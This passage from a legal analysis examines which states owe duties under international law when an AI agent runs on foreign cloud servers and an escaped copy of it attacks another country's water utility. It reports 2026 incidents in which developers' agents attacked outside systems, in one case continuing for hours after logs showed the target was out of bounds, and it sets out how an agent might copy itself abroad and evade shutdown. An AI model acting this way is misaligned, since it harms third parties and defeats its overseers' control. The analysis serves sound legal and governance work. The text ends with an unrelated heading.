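Data from State C to State D may pass through cables and exchanges in several other countries. The voluntary UN norm extends to these transit states. The Tallinn experts also accepted that a transit state has a duty if it knows of the operation and can take feasible steps to end it. Coco and de Souza Dias take a similar position and consider constructive knowledge sufficient, but they list August Reinisch and Markus Beham among the scholars who disagree.

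In practice, a transit state will rarely meet these conditions. Networks break a message into packets, which can take different routes, and the sender has often encrypted the contents. The company that runs a cable can see that two addresses are exchanging data but usually cannot tell an attack from a software update. If the transit state learns of the attack and blocks the connection, the network may send the packets by another route.

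A warning can change this. If State D identifies the attacking machine's address and State C has only one cable to the outside world, the country where that cable lands could stop the traffic. That country might also be able to interrupt the transfer of a model's weights, because a large file takes time to move. One terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. But someone would have to recognize the transfer and warn the government within that time.

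A relay server should be treated differently from a cable. It is a machine on the state's territory that someone has rented or hijacked, and officials can seize it and read its records. The state is in much the same position as any other state that hosts servers, even if the AI model runs elsewhere.

### What a host can see of a rented AI system

The knowledge condition is hard to meet for AI because the host government deals mainly with the cloud company rather than with the foreign developer who rents the company's machines.

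According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), cloud companies commonly charge for AI chips by the hour, minute or second, with separate charges for storage and network use. Their billing records therefore show which account rented how much computing power, for how long, and roughly how much data it sent, but not what the chips were computing. An agent searching a foreign network for weaknesses could generate the same bill as one answering customers' questions. The cloud company might learn more by inspecting the customer's files, but contracts and privacy law often restrict this, and encryption can prevent it.

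State B's government starts with less information. It knows that a data centre exists and uses a lot of power, and it can demand the customer's name. It could also read what the developer has published about its model, including any results from hacking tests. From these sources it might learn that a dangerous capability is present on its territory, but it would still not know of a harmful operation, so under the Tallinn experts' reading it would have no duty yet.

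Researchers have proposed using data-centre companies to narrow this gap. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe legal checks when a customer's software and data arrive at the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that operators could keep records for governments and verify AI companies' commitments about their use of computing power. If many states adopted such checks, a host state without them would find it harder to argue that it could not have known about a system like the one in State B.

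The checks would be less effective against the copy in State C, because it might run on an account opened under a false name or on machines whose owner never agreed to run it. The owner might notice unexplained electricity use or chips that are never idle. Otherwise, D's complaint is likely to be the first sign of the copy.

### Where the AI data centres are and who runs them

The territorial test places the duty on the state where the machines are, so its practical effect depends on which states host them. The most systematic counts of data-centre locations come from Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford, who examined three American and three Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every "cloud region", a cluster of connected data centres in one area, and recorded which of five powerful Nvidia chips customers could rent there.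 They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips, and China and the United States together had 49 of those.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) added three European companies for a second census, bringing the total to nine, with about 70 per cent of the market between them. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, and 132 of these had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training AI models and nine had only chips suited to running them. A New York Times article on the same research, republished by the NZ Herald, gives 32 countries and dates the data to the end of 2024.

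South Africa was the only African country on the list, and Brazil the only South American one. The earlier census had also found AI chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the list of hosts appears to depend on when and how the chips are counted.

The companies that run these sites come from even fewer countries. American companies ran 87 of the 132 sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The American companies had 63 of their sites abroad and the Chinese companies had 19, so foreign companies ran at least 82 of the 132, or 62 per cent. ITPro reports that 26 of the sites were in the United States and 22 in China, which leaves 84 elsewhere. European companies ran only six sites in total, so American or Chinese companies ran at least 78 of those 84, or 93 per cent. In South Africa, iAfrica reports, three of the four sites had American owners and the fourth had a Chinese owner.

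These percentages probably exaggerate foreign ownership, because the census covers only large cloud companies. The researchers acknowledged that smaller local providers could add meaningfully to a country's computing power. Richardson and colleagues searched more widely, collecting public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, including government supercomputers. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects by number and 48 per cent by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value was 56 per cent. Domestic companies in countries other than China operated 11 per cent by value.

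That dataset is also incomplete, since the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. They used investment as a stand-in for computing power, and some of the projects may never be finished. Even so, under both methods, many of the most valuable sites outside the United States belong to or depend on American operators.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips each country has. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the census method shows which types of chip are available at a site, but not how many. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, and none would or could give figures. Most estimates put about half of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. More recent work gives no reason to think ownership has spread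 widely. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that operate or have announced cloud regions in Indonesia, Singapore and India.

Servers are often operated by a company from another state. State B's data centre might belong to a company from State A, or to one from a country with no other connection to the case. B's legal duty is the same either way, because its law applies to both foreign and local companies on its territory. But the records and the staff who know the customers may be at a head office abroad, with only maintenance technicians on site. B's officials can cut power to the whole building, which may serve thousands of other customers, or ask the foreign company which servers to isolate.

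### Accidental locations, short stays and small hosts

State B has a duty to stop the damage even if it had no part in designing the agent, just as Albania's duty did not depend on having laid the mines. Critics of the territorial test can object that an AI system's location is often an accident, since State B may have attracted the developer with cheap electricity. This is a fair complaint about who ought to pay for the damage, but it does not remove State B's duty to stop it. The location of rented AI chips is also often a deliberate choice. Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain that a developer using a public cloud must choose the region that will host its work. The objection fits State C better, because nobody with authority over the system chose to run it there.

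Speed is a more serious problem. A copy could arrive in State C in the morning, disable the utility in State D by noon and move on before D has traced the attack. By the time C's government knew about the copy, there would be nothing left on its territory to stop. If the Tallinn experts are right, C may never have had a duty it could perform. Under Coco and de Souza Dias's approach, C might still be responsible if it learned of the copy too late only because it lacked the minimum machinery. Even after the copy left, C could preserve the server's records and alert the country the copy had moved to.

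The largest models cannot move quite as freely, because they need many powerful chips at once and the big cloud companies offered suitable chips in only about 33 countries. But smaller models can run on more ordinary hardware, and the census leaves out private clusters. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that any smuggled chips in China were probably in such clusters, where they would attract less attention.

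A system may also run in many places at once. If a hundred copies are running in ten countries, each government can shut down only those on its own territory, and each may object that the attack will continue anyway. That is a weak excuse under a duty of effort, because State C must take reasonable steps against the use of its own servers whether or not other hosts do the same. But D needs all ten governments to act, and under the territorial test none of them is responsible for coordinating the others.

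Finally, a small host may lack people who understand AI systems. The UN experts allowed for this by expecting only reasonable steps within a state's capacity. Switching off a server takes little skill, and the developer in State A could help C's officials recognize the copy. Coco and de Souza Dias think that reporting an incident and sharing information about it will be enough in many cases. But a host with less capacity is required to do less, even when the danger to State D is just as great.

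### The result for States A, B and C

State A has few duties under the territorial test once the developer's servers are abroad. Its territory is still used while staff there direct the agent, or if part of the system, such as the scaffold, still runs on machines there. The copy in State C needs neither, so any duty on A to deal with that copy must rest on A's power over the company or on the earlier work of designing and releasing the system.

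State B clearly meets the location condition while the developer rents servers there, and it can find out who the customer is. If the agent attacks State D from those servers and B learns of it, B must take feasible steps to stop it. The Tallinn experts and their critics disagree about whether B must do anything before an attack is near. After the copy has left, B can no longer stop it but can order the cloud company to preserve the records that may show where it went.

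State C has the clearest duty of the three once it knows that the copy is attacking D's water utility and it can find the machines. Before then its duty is weak, because it has no general obligation to search its networks and probably no reason to suspect anything. In most cases C's duty to stop the copy will begin when D complains, and by then the utility may already have failed.

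## Jurisdiction: the developer's home state

The developer designs and trains the system under State A's law, so A can set conditions before the system begins operating, without waiting for a complaint from State D. Article 6 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) requires a state to make operators obtain its authorization before they begin a hazardous activity or make a major change to one. The Commission's examples of a major change include the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Under Article 7, the state must base its authorization decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.

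State A also governs the people who understand the system. Its officials can question the engineers, read the test results and demand the security logs that show how a copy got out. They can have the company tell State C's government how to recognise the copy on a server. Neither the data-centre operator in State B nor the unwitting owner of the machines in State C has this knowledge.

Few states are in A's position. The Oxford census found AI chips in about 33 countries, but most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China. These governments would also find it hard to argue that they lack the means to prevent harm. The International Law Commission expected more care from a state with a well-developed economy and highly evolved structures of governance than from one less well placed.

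Governments were already arguing about companies registered elsewhere after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work from 1997, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* how the disaster affected that work. Developing countries objected that a state might have no real control over the risks of a plant run by a foreign multinational, and no means of discovering them.

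In 1989 Julio Barboza, who then led the work, proposed that a state should owe the duties only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. He later replaced this with a presumption that the state did know, which left the developing countries dissatisfied. The final articles contain neither version, although the commentary still requires that the state knew or should have known of the risk. The dispute was about when to excuse the host state, and it did not lead the Commission to write a separate duty for the home state. State D therefore has to fit A into the general definition of the state of origin.

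### The definition of the state of origin

Article 2(d) defines the state of origin as the state where the activities "are planned or are carried out", either in its territory or "otherwise under the jurisdiction or control" of that state. The activities must be lawful and risk significant harm abroad through their physical consequences. The requirement of physical consequences is already hard to apply to software.

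Many earlier instruments used only "jurisdiction or control". The International Law Commission added "territory" to stress the territorial link, and it treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. If several states have competing jurisdiction over an activity, territorial jurisdiction prevails. This weakens the case against State A if the activity is running the system, because that happens in State B.

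In a June 2001 draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) explained that it chose the word "territory" because of uncertainty about how far states may exercise jurisdiction abroad. The final version omits this explanation but still gives priority to territory. It also keeps an exception for a foreign ship in innocent passage through coastal waters, for which the flag state owes the duty. Rented servers don't fit that exception, because B has full power over its data centres, while a coastal state has to accept limits on its power over the ship.

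The phrase "otherwise under the jurisdiction" covers activities over which international law authorizes a state to exercise its "competence and authority". International law lets states regulate their own companies abroad, so the developer's work in B seems to qualify. But the Commission's examples are activities in outer space and on the high seas, where no state has territory. It may have wanted to cover such places rather than give a second state the duty to prevent harm wherever a foreign company operates.

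The commentary also provides for concurrent jurisdiction, in which case each state must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly with the others. This is hard to reconcile with the priority for territory. One possible reading is that B's rules prevail if they conflict with A's, but A must still take care. The Commission did not explain how concurrent jurisdiction relates to that priority, and it said it was not trying to resolve every conflict of jurisdiction.

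For "control", the Commission relied on the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which held South Africa responsible for its acts there because it physically controlled the territory, even though its presence was illegal. State A does not govern any part of B or C, so "control" gives no further basis for holding A responsible unless the term also covers practical power over the machines.

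### Planning and training

The word "planned" has two possible meanings, and only one brings in State A, where the developer's staff work. If it refers to the place where people make the plans, it covers A. If it refers to timing, an activity is "planned" in the state where someone proposes to carry it out. The run on rented servers was then planned in State B, and the word only makes B's duty begin before the servers start.

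The International Law Commission's commentary on the definition does not explain the word. Its restatement of the definition mentions only activities that "are carried out", and Article 6 likewise requires authorization for activities carried out in a state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control. The timing reading seems more likely, since the articles mainly concern approval of projects in advance. The text still permits the other reading, which has obvious practical appeal when a head office in one state directs a dangerous project in another.

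Even that reading covers only the run in State B, which the developer planned, because nobody in A planned for a copy to run in State C. D would do better to argue that the hazardous activity was the operation in B and that an escape was one of its foreseeable risks. A would then be the state where the developer planned the activity that led to the damage, and D would not have to show that anyone planned what happened in C.

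D could instead treat the training itself as the hazardous activity. If the training takes place in A, A is the territorial state, and D does not need to rely on the word "planned" or the company's nationality. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so D would not have to show that most training runs are dangerous. The Commission also required states to look for activities that carry such risks, so A could not wait for the developer to report such an activity.

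Work inside A could cause damage elsewhere in two ways. An agent may act on outside systems during training or testing, as the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest. Poor security at the developer's offices could also let thieves copy the valuable finished weights. In both cases, D could point to something A failed to regulate in its own territory.

The objection to placing the duty on the developer's home state is that training produces a file, which harms nobody until someone runs it. The International Law Commission's June draft commentary would have strengthened this objection by requiring the harm to flow from the physical quality of the activity and "not from an intervening policy decision". The final commentary drops those words but keeps the example of a weapons stockpile, which excludes the weapons' later use in war. A developer's decision to release a model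 is also a later choice, though developers usually train models in order to release them.

The training argument is therefore weakest when the danger comes from something added later. Suppose a model appears harmless in careful tests in A, and a customer in B then gives it new tools and broad access to other networks. The activity that created the risk took place in B. The argument is much stronger if tests in A would have shown that the model could break into networks and copy itself.

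### Corporate nationality

State A's claim to regulate the developer outside its territory depends on the developer being its national. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1970 decision in the Barcelona Traction case. Barcelona Traction supplied electricity in Spain, was incorporated in Canada and, according to Belgium, had mostly Belgian shareholders. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The Court rejected the claim because the injury was to the company, and the right to claim for a company traditionally belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office.

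Under this rule, a developer's nationality does not depend on where its servers are or on the nationality of its investors. But the Court was deciding which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, and it did not consider which state must restrain a company. Applying the rule to the prevention duty is therefore an inference. It is risky if the company has only a mailing address where it is registered, because the government there might know nothing about AI and have no engineers to question.

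The Commission dealt with letterbox companies in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, which covers claims that states bring on behalf of their nationals. If foreigners control a company that has no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in one other state, that state counts as its state of nationality. A similar rule would suit the duty to prevent harm, because it would identify the government with power over the people in charge.

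Foreign subsidiaries are a harder problem. If the developer forms a company under B's law to run its servers there, that company is B's national even if the parent in A owns every share. The operator of the Bhopal plant was likewise an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide.

State A can still tell the parent how to use its votes and what to supply, but other governments may resist an attempt to command the subsidiary directly. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected, relying on the rule in Barcelona Traction, and the United States lifted the controls later that year. An AI subsidiary may be easier to influence because it often depends on the parent for weights and updates, which A can regulate without claiming any power over the subsidiary.

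A company from State A might also train its model abroad. The state where the training takes place would then be the territorial state, and A would be linked to the company by its nationality and any design work its staff still do at home. The Oxford researchers found that 24 countries have chips suitable for training, so this is a practical option for a developer that dislikes A's rules.

If the developer reincorporates in another state and moves its management there, A loses its nationality link to the company from then on. If A's failure to take care while it governed the company led to the damage, A remains responsible for that failure. The new home state must require authorization for the model even if it was already running, because Article 6 covers existing activities as well as new ones. The possibility of relocation still gives A a reason to regulate lightly, which weakens the practical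 case for relying on home states.

### Making rules and enforcing them

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Nationality is one of the least controversial grounds for making rules about conduct abroad.

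Blackmer v. United States, a 1932 US Supreme Court decision, shows how a government can use both powers. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, ignored orders to return to the United States and testify in criminal trials. American officials could not seize him in France, but an American court fined him and took the money from his property in the United States.

State A could do much the same with the developer. It could order the company to keep a way to shut down its system in State B and to report break-ins, and it could fine the company or prosecute its directors at home if they refused. It could not send inspectors into B's data centre to check. B's privacy law might also forbid the company to hand over records that A's law requires.

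These limits weaken the case against State A less than they seem to. According to the International Law Commission, when a private company carries out a hazardous activity, the state only has to establish a suitable regulatory framework and apply it. State A would therefore breach its duty if it had no rules for dangerous AI or ignored violations it could punish at home, but not if it failed to raid a building in State B.

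State A can do less after the copy reaches State C. The company no longer commands the copy, so an order to the company may achieve nothing. Whether A still owes a duty at that point depends on what counts as control.

### Whether a power to regulate creates a duty

The argument so far shows that State A may regulate the developer's work abroad. A further step is needed to show that the prevention duty requires A to do so. On a literal reading of the 2001 commentary, that step is automatic, because an activity is under a state's jurisdiction if international law authorizes the state to regulate it. The 2025 climate opinion gives this reading some support, since it referred to a state's failure to regulate private actors "under its jurisdiction".

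Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act covers any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use their system's output inside it. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the Union, and fines can depend on its worldwide turnover.

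Suppose the developer in State A sells subscriptions in Europe. The European Union can regulate the company even if it has no engineers or servers there. If the power to regulate were enough to create a duty, all 27 member states, and every other country where the company had customers, could owe State D a duty over a system built by an American company and running in an Asian data centre. Repealing the Act would not release the member states, because on the literal reading the duty depends on what international law permits a state to regulate rather than on the laws it has passed.

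If every power carried a duty, rules based on harmful effects would produce a stranger result, with likely victims sharing the blame. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that a planned British law should cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Under a clause like this, the state best placed to claim power over a foreign developer is a likely victim. In the example, State D could regulate the developer in A, so D would share the blame for failing to restrain that developer.

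Caputo and colleagues intended the clause as a backstop. They wanted Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and to act directly in emergencies, which would leave most supervision to the developer's home state. The British government's September 2026 update on AI did not list a frontier AI bill.

According to the commentary on the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, human rights law does not generally require or forbid states to regulate what their companies do abroad. The Principles are not binding, and the passage does not cover every field of international law, but it shows that governments have treated such regulation as optional.

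A narrower test would require a state to have a link to the activity that creates the risk and the practical ability to enforce rules about it. State A meets both conditions if the developer's managers, engineers and model weights are there. A country that is only a market for the product does not meet them, because it can ban sales but has little control over what happens in A or B. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, although it requires model providers to document their training. Under this test, a European state might have to take care over the service it admits to its market, but not over everything the company does elsewhere.

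This seems the best way to keep the duty on State A without also placing it on many other states. However, no international court has adopted this interpretation for companies operating abroad. The enforcement condition is also a matter of degree, since a threat to bar a developer from the whole European market might influence it more than a small fine at home.

### The human rights route

Human rights treaties offer another basis for a duty on State A. They require a state to protect people within its jurisdiction from private companies as well as from its own officials. But "jurisdiction" in these treaties usually describes the state's relationship with the victim, not with the company. Residents of State D who lost their water would have to show that they were within A's jurisdiction, and human rights bodies disagree about how they could show this.

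The Human Rights Committee is the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under its General Comment 36 on the right to life, states must regulate activities that take place wholly or partly on their territory and have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. The Committee expressly included the activities of companies based in the state's territory. This standard fits State A well because the developer always does some of its work there.

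But the impact must be direct, and in the example the system escapes and runs in State C before it affects people in D. The Committee was also cautious in Yassin v. Canada (2017), in which Palestinian villagers complained about two companies registered in Canada that were building a settlement in the West Bank. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have to ensure that companies under its jurisdiction respect rights abroad. But it found the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not sufficiently shown how a lack of care by Canada made it responsible for what the companies did.

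The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights went furthest towards a duty based on corporate nationality. In General Comment 24 (2017), it called on states to prevent violations abroad by businesses they can control, including companies incorporated under their law or with their seat, central administration or principal place of business in their territory. A state breaches the duty if reasonable measures could have prevented a reasonably foreseeable violation, even if other causes contributed. The treaty protects the right to water, so the case against A closely fits this duty. However, the comment has limited authority because it interprets the treaty without binding the parties and goes well beyond the 2011 Guiding Principles.

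Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about large infrastructure projects that might damage the Caribbean. In advisory opinion OC-23/17, the Court answered that people harmed abroad come within the jurisdiction of the state of origin if there is a causal link between activity in its territory and the violation of their rights, because that state has effective control over the activity. Under this test, State A's jurisdiction depends on which activity caused the harm. A can control training and security at the developer's offices, but it has much less control over the copy in C. The opinion did not decide a case against any state.

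The European Court of Human Rights rejected this approach in Duarte Agostinho (April 2024). Six young people from Portugal had brought a claim over climate change against Portugal and 32 other states. They argued that each government controlled the emissions from its territory and could foresee the effects on people elsewhere. The Court held that they were within Portugal's jurisdiction only, and it dismissed the claim against Portugal because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. Power over the source of the harm, or over interests the applicants wanted to protect, was not enough to establish the other states' jurisdiction. The Court saw no clear limit to such a test, which could bring people almost anywhere in the world within a state's jurisdiction.

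A lawyer for the people in D could argue that the case is different because millions of sources contribute to climate change, while a single developer built the agent. That difference would help them show causation, but the Court's main reason would still apply, since State A has no more control over D's residents than the other governments had over the young people in Portugal. The decision does not affect State D's own claim under customary law, which concerns a duty between states and does not require anyone to be within A's jurisdiction in this special sense.

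The treaties also apply unevenly to the two most important home states. The United States has ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but maintains that it protects only people on US territory. It has not ratified the American Convention, which the Inter-American Court applies. It also has not ratified the economic and social covenant, so it is not bound by the treaty interpreted in General Comment 24, the most helpful text on companies. China has ratified the economic and social covenant but not the civil and political one.

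### How writers on AI use these authorities

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the fullest argument from human rights, contending that states are already obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. It applies the precautionary principle through the right to life. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay in the face of serious or irreversible harm. Because human rights law does not directly bind private companies, the paper places the obligation on governments, whether a public body or a private firm develops the system.

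Druzin and colleagues argue that a rogue AI system could trigger a state's duty to protect life even without a human behind the threat, because the European Court has applied the right to life to a natural disaster. They also conclude, based on General Comment 36 and the Inter-American opinion, that a state must "clearly" address any threat to life that originates in its territory, including threats from AI development, even if the harm occurs abroad.

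"Clearly" is too strong after Duarte Agostinho, which Druzin and colleagues do not address in their passage on cross-border harm. Their reply to uncertainty also has a timing problem. Under the European Court's traditional test, the duty to protect particular people arises when the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life, and there may be no such risk when a developer starts a training run. Druzin and colleagues prefer the Human Rights Committee's test of reasonably foreseeable threats, which do not have to be imminent. But the Committee endorsed precaution in the context of environmental damage and climate change, so Druzin and colleagues are the ones extending it to AI.

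Their argument is strongest for the extreme risk they have in mind. A system that could kill everyone also threatens people in State A, whom A must protect under any of these tests, so the dispute over victims abroad hardly matters. In the water utility case, all the victims are in State D, so the dispute matters a great deal.

Dias took a more cautious position in *AI Agents & Global Governance*, a 2025 Partnership on AI policy brief. One of its main points is that governments have a duty to prevent cross-border harm when they use or regulate agents. According to the organization's summary for Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow agents to be developed and deployed in their territory. The duty would cover harm from malfunction or misuse to other states and to companies and individuals abroad. The summary also describes human rights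 duties beyond a state's borders as arguable. It notes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

This account covers both State A and State B because it names development as well as deployment. But like the argument of Druzin and colleagues, it depends on what happens in a state's territory, not on the company's nationality. Both arguments support a duty on State A while the developer's engineers work there, but they offer little support for a duty on the home state once the company has moved its design and training abroad and kept only its registered office there.

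## Control: which state can stop a running system

State A can give the developer orders, but they achieve little if the developer can no longer stop the system. Control, the last of the three links in the International Law Commission's articles, might then place the duty on whichever state has practical power over the machines. But international courts have used the word "control" for quite different things, and a lawyer who uses the wrong test may hold a state responsible when the duty belongs to another.

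### Control of territory

The Commission took its meaning of control from the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate and stayed after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. The Court based South Africa's responsibility to other states on its physical control of the territory, not on legal title.

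This meaning of control matters for AI only when a data centre stands on land that a foreign power holds. Suppose a neighbour's army occupies the part of State B where the developer rents its servers. The occupier, not B's government, can send people into the building, so the occupier owes the duty to prevent harm. Everywhere else, the ordinary territorial government has physical control, so this test identifies the same state as the territorial test.

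### Control over other people's conduct

In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice considered whether a state was responsible for the acts of fighters it supported. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua blamed it for their killings of civilians. The Court found that even this much support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because that would have required "effective control" of the particular operations in which they were committed. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, which included arming the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan ports.

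The Court applied the same test in the Bosnia Genocide case of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than seven thousand Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The government in Belgrade had supplied those forces and paid some of their officers, but the Court found that Belgrade had neither ordered the massacre nor exercised effective control over the operation. The judges also rejected a looser test of "overall control", which the UN war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used in 1999, because they thought it extended state responsibility too far.

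The effective control test determines whether private conduct counts as the state's own act. A government contract or research grant would fall far short of meeting it. The test does not apply to the duty to prevent harm, which exists to cover private conduct that the state did not direct. If D had to prove effective control before A owed any care, the duty would never cover the conduct of an ordinary company.

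### Capacity to influence

In the Bosnia Genocide case, the Court held that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, even though the massacre was not Serbia's act. The judges considered a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, which depended, among other things, on the state's distance from the events and its political and other links with the main actors. Serbia's government had closer links with the Bosnian Serb leaders than any other government did. It should have known of a serious risk, yet it did nothing. The Court said that a state in this position cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, since the efforts of several states together might have succeeded.

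This is much closer to the position of an AI developer's home state. State A does not need to reach the machine itself if it can influence someone who can.

The judgment has limits as a precedent. The Court said it was not laying down a general rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. The Genocide Convention also binds all its parties wherever they are able to act, so Serbia already had a duty, and its capacity determined only how much it had to do. Under the no-harm rule, by contrast, a state has a duty only if it is linked to the danger through territory, jurisdiction or control.

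If the capacity to stop a system were enough to create the duty, even states with no other part in the case would have it. A fifth state with a skilled intelligence service might be able to disable the copy in State C, and State D could then complain that the fifth state had not done so. The Court ruled out the extreme version of this by requiring states to act only within international law, which may forbid breaking into C's servers. But a powerful government has plenty of lawful influence, such as threatening to withhold trade or aid.

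The Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion gives some support for treating power over the source of harm as a link between a state and a system, because it relied on the state's control over the activity. The European Court rejected that reasoning in Duarte Agostinho. It seems safer to use such power only to decide what a state must do once something else links it to the system. The developer and the work done on State A's territory link A to the system, and what A must do depends on what it can still get the developer to do.

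### Who can stop the system at each stage

Someone can stop an agent by ending the program on the machine where it runs, refusing the requests it sends to a model elsewhere, or cutting its connection. As the system moves, the people who can do these things change, and so do the governments that can order them to do so.

| Stage | Who can stop the system | States that can command them |
|---|---|---|
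| The developer tests or runs it on rented servers | The developer and the cloud company | A for the developer; B and the cloud company's home state for the cloud company |
| A customer's agent sends requests to the developer's model | The developer and the customer | A for the developer; the customer's state for the customer |
| A customer runs an authorized copy on its own cloud account | The customer and the cloud company | The customer's state, the host state and the cloud company's home state |
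| An unauthorized copy runs on a cloud account in C | The cloud company, once it recognizes the copy | C and the cloud company's home state |
| An unauthorized copy runs on private or hijacked machines in C | The owner of the machines, once aware of it | C |
| Nobody has found the copy | Nobody | None |

The developer is best placed to stop a system while it holds the only copy of the weights, but it has to notice that something is wrong. According to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Anthropic found in August 2026 that its agents had attacked outside systems. The attacks had continued for hours after the company's logs showed that the target was out of bounds, although Anthropic had the technical power to stop its agents throughout.

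A cloud company can suspend an account without understanding the model running on it. Its staff can often do this from another country, so the company's home state has a way to stop a system running abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can already make cloud companies hand over data that they control but store abroad. The act covers only evidence, but an order to suspend an account would work in a similar way, and State C might object to it as interference. Since American companies ran most of the AI sites in the Oxford census, the United States might be able to have a copy in State C stopped even if the developer was from another country.

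The account holder, usually the person who gave the agent its task, can end the scaffold program and withdraw the passwords the agent is using. If the agent is an unauthorized copy, the account may be stolen or registered under a false name, and then only the cloud company can act.

Once a copy is running on machines that nobody has identified, State C has the legal power to stop it but does not know whom to use that power against. State D can disconnect the water utility from the internet or block the addresses the commands come from. This protects the pumps, but the copy keeps running and can attack something else.

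### Whether the home state's duty survives the loss of control

When the developer can no longer stop the copy in State C, State A can argue that its duty has ended. The 2001 articles apply to activities in A's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, and the copy's activity in C arguably falls outside all three. Due diligence requires only feasible measures, and A has nobody it can order to switch off the machine. A continuing duty might also give C an excuse to wait for A to act. If the weights were stolen, A could add that it is no more responsible for what the thieves do with them than for what a burglar does with a stolen car.

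State D answers that A failed earlier, when it did have power over the developer. If A never required proper security for the weights, that neglect caused the loss of control. Excusing A would be odd, because a government whose developer let the weights escape would be better off than one whose developer kept them and let the agent do the same damage. A system that can break into a water utility is also more like explosives than a stolen car, and governments regulate the storage of explosives partly because theft is foreseeable.

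A might use the Commission's articles on state responsibility to argue that it had no duty left on the day the pumps stopped. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and Article 13 requires the duty to bind the state at that time. But Article 13 deals mainly with changes in the law, so that a state is not judged by a treaty it joined later. Here the law stayed the same, and A lost the ability to comply with it. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force makes compliance impossible, but not if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation.

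Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that a state can be responsible before anyone deploys a system, if it fails to ensure that development complies with its international obligations. She writes about military AI but considers many of her arguments relevant to regulating AI more broadly. She adds that a responsible state must end its wrongful conduct and offer assurances against repetition, as well as repair the damage. State A could still do this after the copy had gone. If weak security rules were the wrongful omission, A would have to tighten them, although this would not affect the copy in C.

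A may also have duties that begin with the escape. Article 12 of the prevention articles requires the states concerned to exchange information while an activity is under way, and for as long as they consider appropriate after it ends. Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify, without delay, states that an emergency is likely to affect. Neither duty requires power over the machine. In Corfu Channel, Albania was similarly at fault for failing to warn ships about mines. But the mines were in Albania's own waters, so the case supports a duty on A only by analogy.

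On balance, C should have the duty to switch off the copy, while A should remain responsible for any earlier failure. A must also do what it still can, such as having the developer explain how to recognise the copy and withdraw any passwords it is using. If A had required good security and thieves got through anyway, A would owe only this warning and help. Publishing the weights is different because the developer gives up control on purpose. If A knew the model was dangerous and allowed its release, A could hardly complain afterwards that nobody could recall the file.

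No court has decided these questions for software. But in the best-documented incidents of 2026, the developers still held the models, so the arguments about escaped copies did not arise.

### The Medicare statistics portal

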